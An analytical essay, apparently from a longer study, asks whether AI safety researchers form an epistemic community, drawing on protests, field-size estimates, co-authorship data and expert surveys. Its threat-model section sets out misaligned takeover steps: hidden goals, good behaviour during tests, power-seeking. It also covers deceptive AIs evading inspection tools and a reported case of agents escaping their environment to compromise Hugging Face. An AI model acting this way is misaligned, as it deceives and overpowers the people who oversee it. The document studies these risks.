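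Protest has grown since then, though it started very small. In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London office. He told Transformer that a small, brief protest he had attended earlier was not an effective way to pressure a company.

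In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In September about two dozen people attended a "Stop the AI Race" rally at a software conference in the same city (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The highest figure is around 1,000, for a rally on 21 November by PauseAI, which campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI. That figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from an article on a small news site (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Mills also reported that hundreds marched in London on 5 December, but environmental campaigners co-organised that march, which also opposed new data centres.

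Temperament partly explains the low turnout. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". A few of them switch to activism entirely. *PauseAI* (2026), a Walsroder Zeitung article about why so few people protest, profiles Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist.

PauseAI US comes closest to the textbook idea of a social movement. It welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, if they agree with its proposed solutions. Members of an epistemic community would also need to share causal beliefs, which PauseAI US does not require.

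### The debate over mass mobilisation

People in the field disagree about whether AI safety should become a mass movement. Those who favour it argue that quiet persuasion has produced results that are easily reversed. Safety advocates counted President Biden's 2023 executive order and parts of the EU's AI Act among their successes, but President Trump rescinded the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay the Act. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, concluded in a 2025 report that AI advocacy had focused too much on insiders and that social movements might suit a fast-changing technology. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety could never match the industry's money unless it allied with groups that have their own power.

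An AI safety movement could draw on public discontent with AI. In an NBC News poll, American voters viewed AI more negatively on balance than they viewed the immigration enforcement agency ICE. But a 2025 survey by Seismic found that existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group, so a mass movement would have to recruit people through their concerns about jobs, children and surveillance. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes grassroots campaigns that already include artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren, most of whom object to what technology companies are doing for reasons that don't depend on a theory of alignment.

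Leicht, the most prominent opponent of a popular movement, argues that it would take up poor policies and neglect the catastrophic risks that prompted it. He also thinks the field's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's general support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, expects passionate people who understand the issues poorly to overwhelm any broad alliance, and gives data centres' water use as an example.

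Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, thinks technical people underestimate the public. But she concedes that climate groups with very different tactics stay united because they all want to slow and reverse warming, and she doubts that the different parts of AI safety and ethics could agree on one goal. This concession supports Leicht's side more than the charge that the public is ignorant does, because campaigners can teach people about AI more easily than they can reconcile incompatible aims.

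Violence is another worry. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Social movement researchers study the "radical flank effect", in which extreme activists change how people see moderate ones. Rogers cites Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation and helped moderate groups win policy changes. Campos and Schiff note that studies have found both good and bad effects, so the theory gives AI campaigners little guidance.

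Political advocacy can also fall between expert advice and mass protest. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay by someone who has briefed Republican congressional staff, argues for moving resources from AI governance research to political advocacy. The author faults earlier advocates for backing an executive order that only one party supported, and recommends endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties. This work needs professional lobbyists more than crowds, so it would strengthen AI safety as an advocacy coalition without making it a social movement.

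Some of the field's most committed insiders have turned to public persuasion. MIRI treated it as a distraction for decades, but its president, Nate Soares, has toured to promote a book for general readers and spoke at the March protest. The Center for AI Safety has been more cautious. In 2025 it hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to direct public engagement, and parted with him about two weeks later after clips emerged of him talking about burning down AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down. The centre evidently thought it had a reputation for expertise to protect.

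### The argument from Haas's own grid, and three replies

The most direct argument against calling AI safety researchers an epistemic community uses Haas's classification, in which groups that share values but dispute causal beliefs are interest groups or social movements. AI safety researchers share a commitment to preventing catastrophe, but they disagree about how hard alignment is, how suddenly AI will improve and whether safety-minded companies help. Under this classification, they would therefore be an interest group or social movement.

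Campos and Schiff explain why these disputes persist. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can learn from past cases, and if no catastrophe occurs, it will be hard to say which grant or policy prevented it. Environmentalists can measure carbon dioxide or water quality, but funders of AI safety have to use indirect indicators, which they choose according to the strategic views in dispute. If this is right, time alone may not settle the disputes, because the field lacks the feedback that normally brings experts to agree.

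The argument is valid, but whether its second premise is true depends on how precise a shared causal belief has to be. Nearly everyone in the field believes that developers might lose control of very capable AI systems. If that is enough, the premise is false, but if they must also agree on how this would happen and what would prevent it, the premise looks strong. The grid doesn't settle this because it has no cells for partly shared beliefs.

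One reply is that epistemic communities are political too. Haas wrote that their members' normative commitments shape the work they do and the groups they join, and that their networks give moral support for "sometimes socially and politically marginalized beliefs". James Sebenius, a negotiation specialist whose critique Dunlop summarises, went further and argued that experts gain influence by bargaining, as they try to turn a "natural coalition" of people who already agree with them into a "winning coalition". This reply answers critics who think that lobbying or strong values disqualify AI safety researchers, but it doesn't answer the grid argument, which is about the researchers' lack of causal agreement.

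A more promising reply is that an epistemic community can exist inside a wider coalition. Haas describes how several groups of natural scientists working on Mediterranean pollution control allied themselves with an ecological epistemic community while sharing only some of its beliefs. In *Understanding policy stability and change*, a study of Dutch policy on coastal flooding from 1945 to 2003, Meijerink found that the epistemic community and advocacy coalition frameworks overlap and sometimes compete but mostly complement each other. On this view, PauseAI, the political committees and sympathetic officials could be a coalition, with a smaller group of researchers supplying its ideas. The coalition's protests would then not be evidence against the researchers being an epistemic community. But this reply requires identifying those researchers and showing that they agree about causes, and the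 split that dates from 2015 divides researchers as well as campaigners.

The third reply is that one person can have several roles. Soares runs a research institute and speaks at rallies. *When are scientists neutral experts or strategic policy makers?* (Ingold 2018) distinguishes between scientists who act as neutral experts, brokers between coalitions, and advocates within a coalition. The labels therefore describe what people do together on a given issue, and speaking at a protest doesn't negate someone's research.

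However, politicians have to believe in the separation. Leicht writes in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that in 2023, advocates could present the issue to politicians who had no settled view of it. Now politicians have heard the main arguments and often think they understand the subject, so advising them resembles ordinary lobbying. Haas's theory starts with decision makers who know they are uncertain. As decision makers become more confident, the same researchers may stop functioning as an epistemic community and function only as a coalition, even if their beliefs haven't changed.

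### Observations that would separate the labels

Protests, grants and friendships are compatible with all three labels. The following observations would distinguish them better.

| What to observe | Epistemic community | Advocacy coalition | Social movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be a full member | People with recognised expertise | Anyone active on the policy who shares the policy core and coordinates | Anyone who supports the cause |
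| Which dispute would split the group | One about causes that debate fails to settle | One about the policy core | One about values or tactics |
| How members judge a compromise | By its effect on the problem | Also by what their opponents gain | By whether supporters would accept it |
| What officials want from the group | An explanation of the problem | Arguments and allies | A sign of public feeling |

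AI safety includes PauseAI, which is a movement, as well as technical research teams, which are not, so there is reason to classify organisations separately. *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems* (Weible, 2008) distinguishes three ways officials use expert information. They may act directly on a finding (instrumental use), change their minds gradually as evidence accumulates (learning), or cite research to support a position they already hold (political use). If officials mostly used AI safety research politically, the researchers would be serving a coalition, even if they did not see themselves that way.

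A US federal draft in 2026 came close to testing how AI safety groups judge a compromise. According to Leicht's *the flood*, it would have strengthened and funded the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in exchange for overriding many state AI laws. Leicht thought the gains for safety were real, though he accepted that the state laws were strong and that a better deal might come. Prominent AI safety policy groups forcefully rejected the draft and treated the override as proof that industry had captured the process.

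This looks like the behaviour of a coalition, and the accusation of capture resembles the devil shift. But a group concerned only with reducing risk could also have rejected the draft if it thought the state laws would prevent more harm than a stronger federal centre. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how the groups rated the state laws and the federal centre before the draft appeared. If they rated the centre higher and still refused the exchange, they were acting as a coalition.

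## The case that there are several expert groups, and who belongs to them

"AI safety researchers" may not refer to a single group. People use the phrase for mathematicians who study idealised agents, engineers who test chatbots before release and policy specialists who draft rules for AI companies. Some of these groups might meet Haas's criteria while others do not. His scheme allows for this, since he treated economists as a profession but thought the Keynesians among them could be an epistemic community.

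One problem with the analogy is that Keynesians are by definition economists with a particular view of how economies work, so their agreement about causes is unsurprising. An analyst could also sort AI safety researchers by belief until each group agreed, but the groups would then meet the criterion of shared causal beliefs trivially. For the test to be informative, the analyst has to identify a group's members by some other feature, such as their aims or employers, before asking what they believe.

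### Aims and topics

The widest way to draw the boundary is by aim. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a definition on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes research on biased hiring software, privacy and misinformation. They argue that this is the best definition to have, but concede that the field does not follow it. They think many researchers would accept it if asked but in practice treat work on bias as marginal to safety.

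The definition classifies projects, but Haas's criteria apply to people. Under this definition, a computer scientist who spent one year on bias and the next on making models faster would join the field and then leave it. The people it covers would also share little beyond wanting AI to do less harm, which is a principled belief, not a causal one.

Even definitions of AI safety research based on its aim can disagree. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research on emerging technology, defines it as work that tries to ensure that systems "effectively perform their intended functions" with few adverse side effects in real-world conditions. If a face-recognition system works exactly as a repressive government intended, research on preventing the resulting harm would count as AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, but it fits ETO's poorly because the system performs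 its intended function.

Another approach is to look at topics and methods. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. They added papers connected to 11 influential works and kept 383 of 2,783 candidates. The most common risk was noise and outliers, where a system performs badly on messy or unusual data. The least common of their eight categories was undesirable behaviour, which includes studies of whether an AI agent would accept correction and what happens if it can rewrite its own code.

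On this evidence, AI safety looks much like ordinary safety engineering, which is what Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to show. But their choice of what to include partly produced this result. A search for "robust" will find many papers about messy data, and the review left out online forums where researchers debate alignment, such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The search also ended in November 2023, before much of the recent work on language models.

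### Employers and labels

The most recent careful estimate of the field's size counts people by employer. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy, up from estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. These figures come from listing organisations and making an "intuitive guess" at how many of each one's staff worked on safety, based on its team page, LinkedIn presence and published work.

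The total is probably too low. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the analysis counted 30. Another noticed that the new version had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true current number might be 50–100% higher. Part of that revision, however, comes from the new version's assumption that every organisation has always been as large as it is now.

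For Haas's test, who is on the list matters more than how long it is. The list includes 20 people at PauseAI, 50 at the European AI Office (a regulator), and 15 at the AI Now Institute (Ahmed's former employer). These people could hardly be a single network of experts with a common view of causes.

The list also misses many academics who do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation. Three leading machine-learning conferences accepted about 2,300 safety papers between 2019 and 2026, but only about 600 of these have a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder.

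An analyst could instead let researchers label themselves. Google Scholar users choose the topics on their own profiles, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found more than 300 researchers under "AI governance", up from 45 in 2022. But labels reflect allegiance as well as work. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that if "safety" refers only to extinction, biased policing seems not to be a safety issue for the people it harms. Researchers who dislike that implication may prefer to call themselves AI ethicists. A self-described safety community therefore excludes many of the people who would disagree with it, and will look more united than the full set of experts on AI harms.

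### Safety and ethics as separate networks

The split between safety and ethics is the only one of these divisions that researchers have measured on a large scale. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined who writes papers with whom. It started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. It scored each paper from 0 (all matching keywords came from the ethics list) to 1 (all came from the safety list), and scored each author based on their papers. The author network left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced it from 20,690 people to 4,564.

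The main measure was homophily, the tendency to collaborate with one's own kind. Here it is the share of co-authorship ties that join two people in the same category:

$$\text{homophily} = \frac{\text{ties within safety} + \text{ties within ethics}}{\text{all ties}}$$

The result was 83.1%, whereas two equally large groups that mixed at random would score about 50%. Of the ties that involved a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. (The overall figure is higher than both because a tie across the divide counts against each group but only once in the total.)

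However, many authors don't fit clearly on either side. The study classes 51% of the 4,564 authors as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both lists. The three homophily figures are exactly consistent with there being only two categories, so the calculation seems to have either assigned the mixed authors to a side or left them out. Either way, the figures don't show the people who work on both subjects. A second network, which links papers that share an author, shows more overlap, since only 46.5% of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers.

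*Mind the Gap!* also describes contact between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But randomly shuffling the labels only lowers that figure to 52.9%, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

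So the two communities are distinct but connected. The data cover conference papers and omit journals, preprints and company reports, and co-authorship does not show who reads whom. More importantly for Haas's test, the study treats safety researchers as a single group, so it could not detect a division among them, such as one between academics and company researchers.

According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social and technical systems that reproduce old inequalities. If this is right, a community combining the two groups would lack the shared causal beliefs that Haas describes, even if its members wrote many more papers together.

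They may still work on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and labelled each with up to three kinds of risk. Seven kinds were prominent in both fields:

- a lack of interpretability, meaning that people cannot tell why a system produced its output;
- poor specification of what a system should do;
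- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce;
- weak governance;
- a lack of transparency about data;
- changes in data after training;
- malicious use.

Other risks appeared almost entirely in one side's papers. Ethics papers covered algorithmic management of workers and the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions. Safety papers covered malicious outsiders who tamper with an AI system's reward signals, as well as AI systems that improve themselves or collude with one another.

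Ethics and safety researchers both study interpretability, but often for different purposes. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations that the people affected by a decision can use, perhaps to challenge it. Safety researchers more often want to trace a model's internal computations so that they can monitor and control the model. The two fields therefore share problems more than practices in interpretability, and a policy enterprise requires both.

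The map probably overstates the overlap somewhat. Its ethics papers come from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, so an alignment paper at AIES would count as ethics. Its safety papers come from the earlier review and from a list of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. One person did all the labelling, using only titles and abstracts. The abstracts in the two fields have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more similar.

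### The clusters insiders name

Insiders also divide AI safety into groups. In 2026, some of them disagreed about whom a gathering of leading figures in the field had represented. One said it had represented the cluster around effective altruism, Constellation (a research centre in Berkeley) and Trajan House (an office in Oxford), and listed five other clusters. The last column of the table gives the category in Haas's scheme that seems to fit each cluster best.

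| Cluster | Who belongs to it | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation and effective altruism | Researchers, funders and organisers around the two offices | Possibly an epistemic community |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | The institute and people who share its pessimism about controlling superintelligent AI | Possibly an epistemic community |
| PauseAI | Campaigners for a moratorium on advanced AI | Social movement |
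| Academic machine learning | University researchers who work on safety problems | Discipline |
| Frontier laboratories | Safety staff at companies such as Anthropic | Closest to a bureaucratic agency |
| Multi-agent and social risks | Researchers who study how AI systems interact with one another and with institutions | Too loosely defined to classify |

MIRI's cluster most resembles the Keynesians. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known figure, argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. This is a definite causal belief, and it leads directly to a policy of not building such a system. But Haas also required recognised expertise, which may be hard to claim for a group whose conclusions most other AI researchers reject. The institute is also changing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI's technical research as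 having ended in 2024 and separately lists MIRI as an advocacy organisation.

The Constellation cluster has the stronger social ties, including the common recruitment channels and meetings that Cross counted towards cohesion. It is less clear whether its members agree about causes, and surveys of safety researchers are the best place to look. One participant in the argument guessed that the people invited to the gathering, most of whom he placed in this cluster, represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. If that is roughly correct, a government that treated their views as the whole field's would miss most of the field's thinking.

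Safety staff at the laboratories are hard to place because many have the same training as people in the other clusters, and some used to belong to those clusters, but they also resemble Haas's bureaucracies in that their employers have missions and budgets to protect. The insider who listed these clusters did not think the Anthropic cluster had a coherent worldview, but described it as more favourable towards racing to build advanced AI than the Constellation cluster.

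All of this rests on an insider's sketch, not measurements. Bristow and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any list of camps is adequate. They identify many separate questions on which people disagree, including whether recent AI systems are a real leap in capability and whether openly released models will be dangerous. Someone can agree with one camp on the first question and with its rivals on the second. If the answers vary independently, people's views may not form natural clusters.

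The same paper nonetheless describes the alignment community as consisting largely of "a particular epistemic community" whose members want to reduce existential risk. By this it means a group with its own culture and norms, and it doesn't show that the members share causal beliefs. A study of co-authorship or training within AI safety, like the one that compared safety with ethics, could show whether the clusters exist. An analyst could then survey each cluster's causal beliefs without having chosen its members for those beliefs.

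### What AI researchers at large worry about

If the community included everyone who does AI research, few members would name catastrophe as their main concern. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people whose AI papers had appeared on a large preprint server since 2020. About 7.6% of them started the survey, and the final dataset has 4,260 responses from more than 90 countries. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

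Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and companies.

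A researcher who put the risk of extinction at 10% might still worry most about jobs, so the 3% figure doesn't show that the other 97% dismiss the danger. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together, the five categories cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could fall into several. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, adds that few people who mentioned misuse explained what they had in mind, and some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes.

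The respondents were also volunteers, who may differ from other AI researchers. They answered in June and July 2024, and their views may have changed after more than two years of rapid progress in AI. Beliefs about the technology's future seem to affect these worries. Of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

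An older survey, from 2023, asked 2,778 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and journals, among other things, for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they could foresee the future, and that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. But answers to their own question don't separate people who think extinction is impossible from people who rank it second among their worries.

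Another survey they discuss, by Bao and colleagues, suggests that many AI researchers take the risks seriously without thinking mainly about extinction. Of 2,352 AI scientists, 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. In Haas's scheme, AI researchers as a whole would be a discipline, since they share much technical knowledge but have no joint programme on catastrophic risk. A government that chose its advisers from this group would hear mostly about misuse, misinformation and jobs, whereas many advisers from AI safety organisations would have joined those organisations because they feared a catastrophe.

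Yet concern about catastrophe extends well beyond those organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues identified 165,226 people who had written AI papers. If 3.4% of them considered existential risk their greatest worry, they would number about 5,600, roughly nine times the estimated technical staff of the AI safety field. This figure is rough because the respondents were volunteers, but it suggests that most researchers who share the field's central worry may work outside it.

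## Whether they share causal beliefs about how AI could cause catastrophe

AI safety researchers might disagree about whether a given mechanism could cause a catastrophe, which possible mechanism matters most, or how likely a catastrophe is. Haas's criterion directly concerns only the first two questions, because he did not think governments needed experts to guess the probability of single events.

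Two researchers who both put the risk of catastrophe at 20% would give a minister quite different advice if one expected AI systems to seize power and the other expected a dictator to use AI to rule indefinitely. Two others who put the risk at 5% and 50%, but agreed on how the catastrophe would happen, would recommend similar precautions and disagree about how much to spend on them. Beliefs about mechanism and probability partly overlap, though, because people who rank one mechanism above another are often judging relative probability, and an estimate close to 0% or 100% usually rests on a claim about mechanism.

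### The main threat models

A threat model is an account of the steps by which AI could lead to catastrophe. The best known is misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and seize control from humans. It has roughly five steps:

1. Developers build highly capable AI agents that can plan and act over long periods.
2. Training leaves some of these agents with goals the developers did not intend.
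3. The developers don't notice, perhaps because the agents behave well during tests.
4. The agents seek power, because money, computing resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.
5. The agents gain enough power to overrule humans permanently.

Safety researchers disagree about several steps. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean's report on 17 interviews with experts in the field, Alex Turner objected to the idea that AI would misread its instructions like a literal-minded genie. He said language models usually work out what a user wants from a few words, and he thought an AI takeover was possible only if a human asked for it. Adam Gleave defended the last step against the objection that an AI is only a "brain in a vat". He argued that a thousand copies of a system no cleverer than himself, working constantly,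 would outnumber most academic departments and could do great damage.

Researchers also disagree about whether developers would notice bad goals. In a 2026 poll by CaML, a group that tries to make AI systems compassionate, 84% of the forum readers who voted expected deceptive AIs to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their internal workings. CaML's panel of 14 researchers was much more evenly split. The panel is a poor sample of the field, since about half its members focus on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, but some of their comments explain the split. One member thought such tools would work if developers took reasonable precautions in training, while another expected an arms race.

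Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI paused parts of its development work. The incident makes a loss of control easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that the agents were seeking lasting power.

In an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group uses obedient AI to seize lasting power. Rulers normally depend on soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse an order. AI systems that did their work and obeyed one person would remove that check. Unlike misaligned takeover, which happens because alignment fails, this kind of takeover becomes easier if alignment succeeds and the wrong people give the orders.

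Misuse covers deliberate attacks, such as releasing an engineered disease. The attacker needs access to a capable AI, a way past its safeguards and the physical means to act, but doesn't need to control anything afterwards. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical precautions, and did the same for the centralisation of power. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

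In gradual disempowerment, companies and governments hand decisions to AI because rivals that do so get ahead, and people lose power without an attack or a coup. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that competition can produce outcomes nobody wants, because it favours whatever behaviour survives best. As AI does more of the work, people lose the bargaining power that came from their labour. Daniel Filan told McLean that humans might end up in something like a wildlife preserve, while AI systems ran an economy that barely needed people. Gillian Hadfield described a faster breakdown, in which people stop trusting banks and courts because the AI systems in them don't follow social rules.

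| Threat model | Whom the AI obeys | A precaution against it |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | Nobody, once it has enough power | Tests for hidden goals |
| AI-enabled human takeover | A small group | Wide access to powerful AI, or outside checks on those who control it |
| Misuse | An attacker | Restricted access to dangerous capabilities |
| Gradual disempowerment | Many competing owners | Rules that keep people in charge of important decisions |

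Some of these precautions conflict. Nora Belrose, who worried most about extreme inequality, told McLean that releasing AI models openly would spread their benefits and stop elites from controlling them. Another interviewee considered the misuse of open models an existential threat. They could agree that both dangers are real and still want opposite policies, so disagreement about which mechanism matters most is a serious problem for a group that wants to advise governments.

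### Surveys from 2020 to 2024

In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. They published the results in 2021. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios. This design separates respondents' views on how AI would cause a catastrophe from their views on how likely one is, so it fits Haas's criterion of shared causal beliefs unusually well.

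The scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence, several AIs that training had accidentally made power-seeking, AIs that pursued easily measured targets instead of what people care about, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse of AI. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of these and 20% for "other scenarios". Individual estimates varied widely despite the similar medians. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios.

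Respondents had little confidence in their rankings, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty). The survey therefore found strong disagreement about which mechanism matters most, but little sign that respondents had firmly ruled any out. The three scenarios about misaligned AI had a combined median of 50%, so the field had no single dominant worry at the time.

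Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked about probability more directly in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The second was how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, but one person answered about 2% to both questions and another answered 98% and 96%.

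The gap between a respondent's two answers can be more informative than either answer alone. One person answered 20% to the research question and 90% to the other, explaining that technical research was necessary but that preventing disaster would take much more. Another worried that developers might ignore researchers' recommendations. Beliefs about what would prevent a catastrophe are part of what Haas meant by causal beliefs, and on these the two respondents disagreed with colleagues who gave similar answers to both questions. Bensinger, himself an insider, had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would answer above 10% to the research question. Only 11 of the 19 he could identify did, so he had overestimated how much his colleagues agreed.

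McLean interviewed 17 people between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more support for misaligned takeover than for any other story. Seven accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. McLean counted only views that came up in conversation, so the other eight did not necessarily doubt it. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so he probably understated both the support for the takeover story and how deeply the field is divided.

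His interviewees also disagreed about what sort of AI would be dangerous. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Four thought AI progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely.

### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

The fullest recent survey of the field's leading figures covered attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, whose guest list some insiders criticised. The organisers ran the survey in February 2026, and 59 people agreed to make their answers public.

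Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports that the median was only 5% in an earlier survey that asked machine-learning researchers at large how likely human-level AI was to turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

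Part of the spread in answers at the Summit came from the wording of the question. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment much more likely, and another did not count a future still shaped by human preferences as disempowerment. The question also covered every cause, not only AI, and one person was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

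The organisers then asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 people wanted more work on it. Work on "better futures" scored +0.51. Misaligned takeover scored −0.14, which is surprising because the field formed around that risk.

The answers behind that average differed according to when respondents expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2033. Respondents whose own 50% date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards devoting more resources to the risk of misaligned takeover, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. Those who expected AGI sooner also tended to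 give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

Attendees could also choose, from a list of 14 sub-fields, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of respondents. Both questions were about extra resources, so neither this ranking nor the score for misaligned takeover shows that attendees had stopped believing in the danger. Several people may have given misaligned takeover a lower score because it already gets so much attention, and one said they had focused on whatever seemed most neglected.

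A critic of the survey argued that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas. He also said they had recommended widely read memos promoting work on human takeover before polling people about it. The organisers accepted that the guest list favoured one cluster, but replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

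The criticism weakens some findings more than others. If the organisers selected people for agreement, the strong support for work on human takeover may not extend to the rest of the field. But the same selection should have made the risk estimates more alike, so a range of 5% to 95% is good evidence that respondents disagree about probability.

The attendees mostly belong to the same cluster, but they disagreed in their memos about causes and remedies, which bears more directly on Haas's criterion. Some thought alignment might be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in recent models. Others thought today's models were already misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous in more capable systems. They also disagreed about whether using AI for alignment research was a real strategy or only a hope.

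### How safety researchers differ from other AI experts

If AI safety researchers have causal beliefs of their own, their views should differ from those of other AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in AI, and found two clusters of beliefs. The first is that AI is a "controllable tool" that people can switch off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The second is that AI is an "uncontrollable agent" that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Safety researchers were more likely to hold the second set of beliefs.

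These may not be two separate camps. Field grouped statements whose answers correlated at 0.25 or more, and people spread evenly along a single scale from relaxed to alarmed would produce the same pattern. The average answers by profession, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), are more useful.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
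| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers differ most from the other respondents on whether the risks are overstated. Among more specific claims about AI, they differ most on whether people could always turn off a misbehaving system. They differ much less on whether such a system would develop a drive to preserve itself, although that belief is central to the usual account of AI takeover. This suggests that doubt about human control distinguishes the field more than a theory of where bad goals come from. But the evidence is very limited. Only about 9% of the sample worked in safety, and apparently only seven of them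 answered these questions, since every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh. Most came from a single fellowship programme.

Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about alignment. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. He concluded that explaining basic concepts better might help. Concern could also lead to knowledge, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

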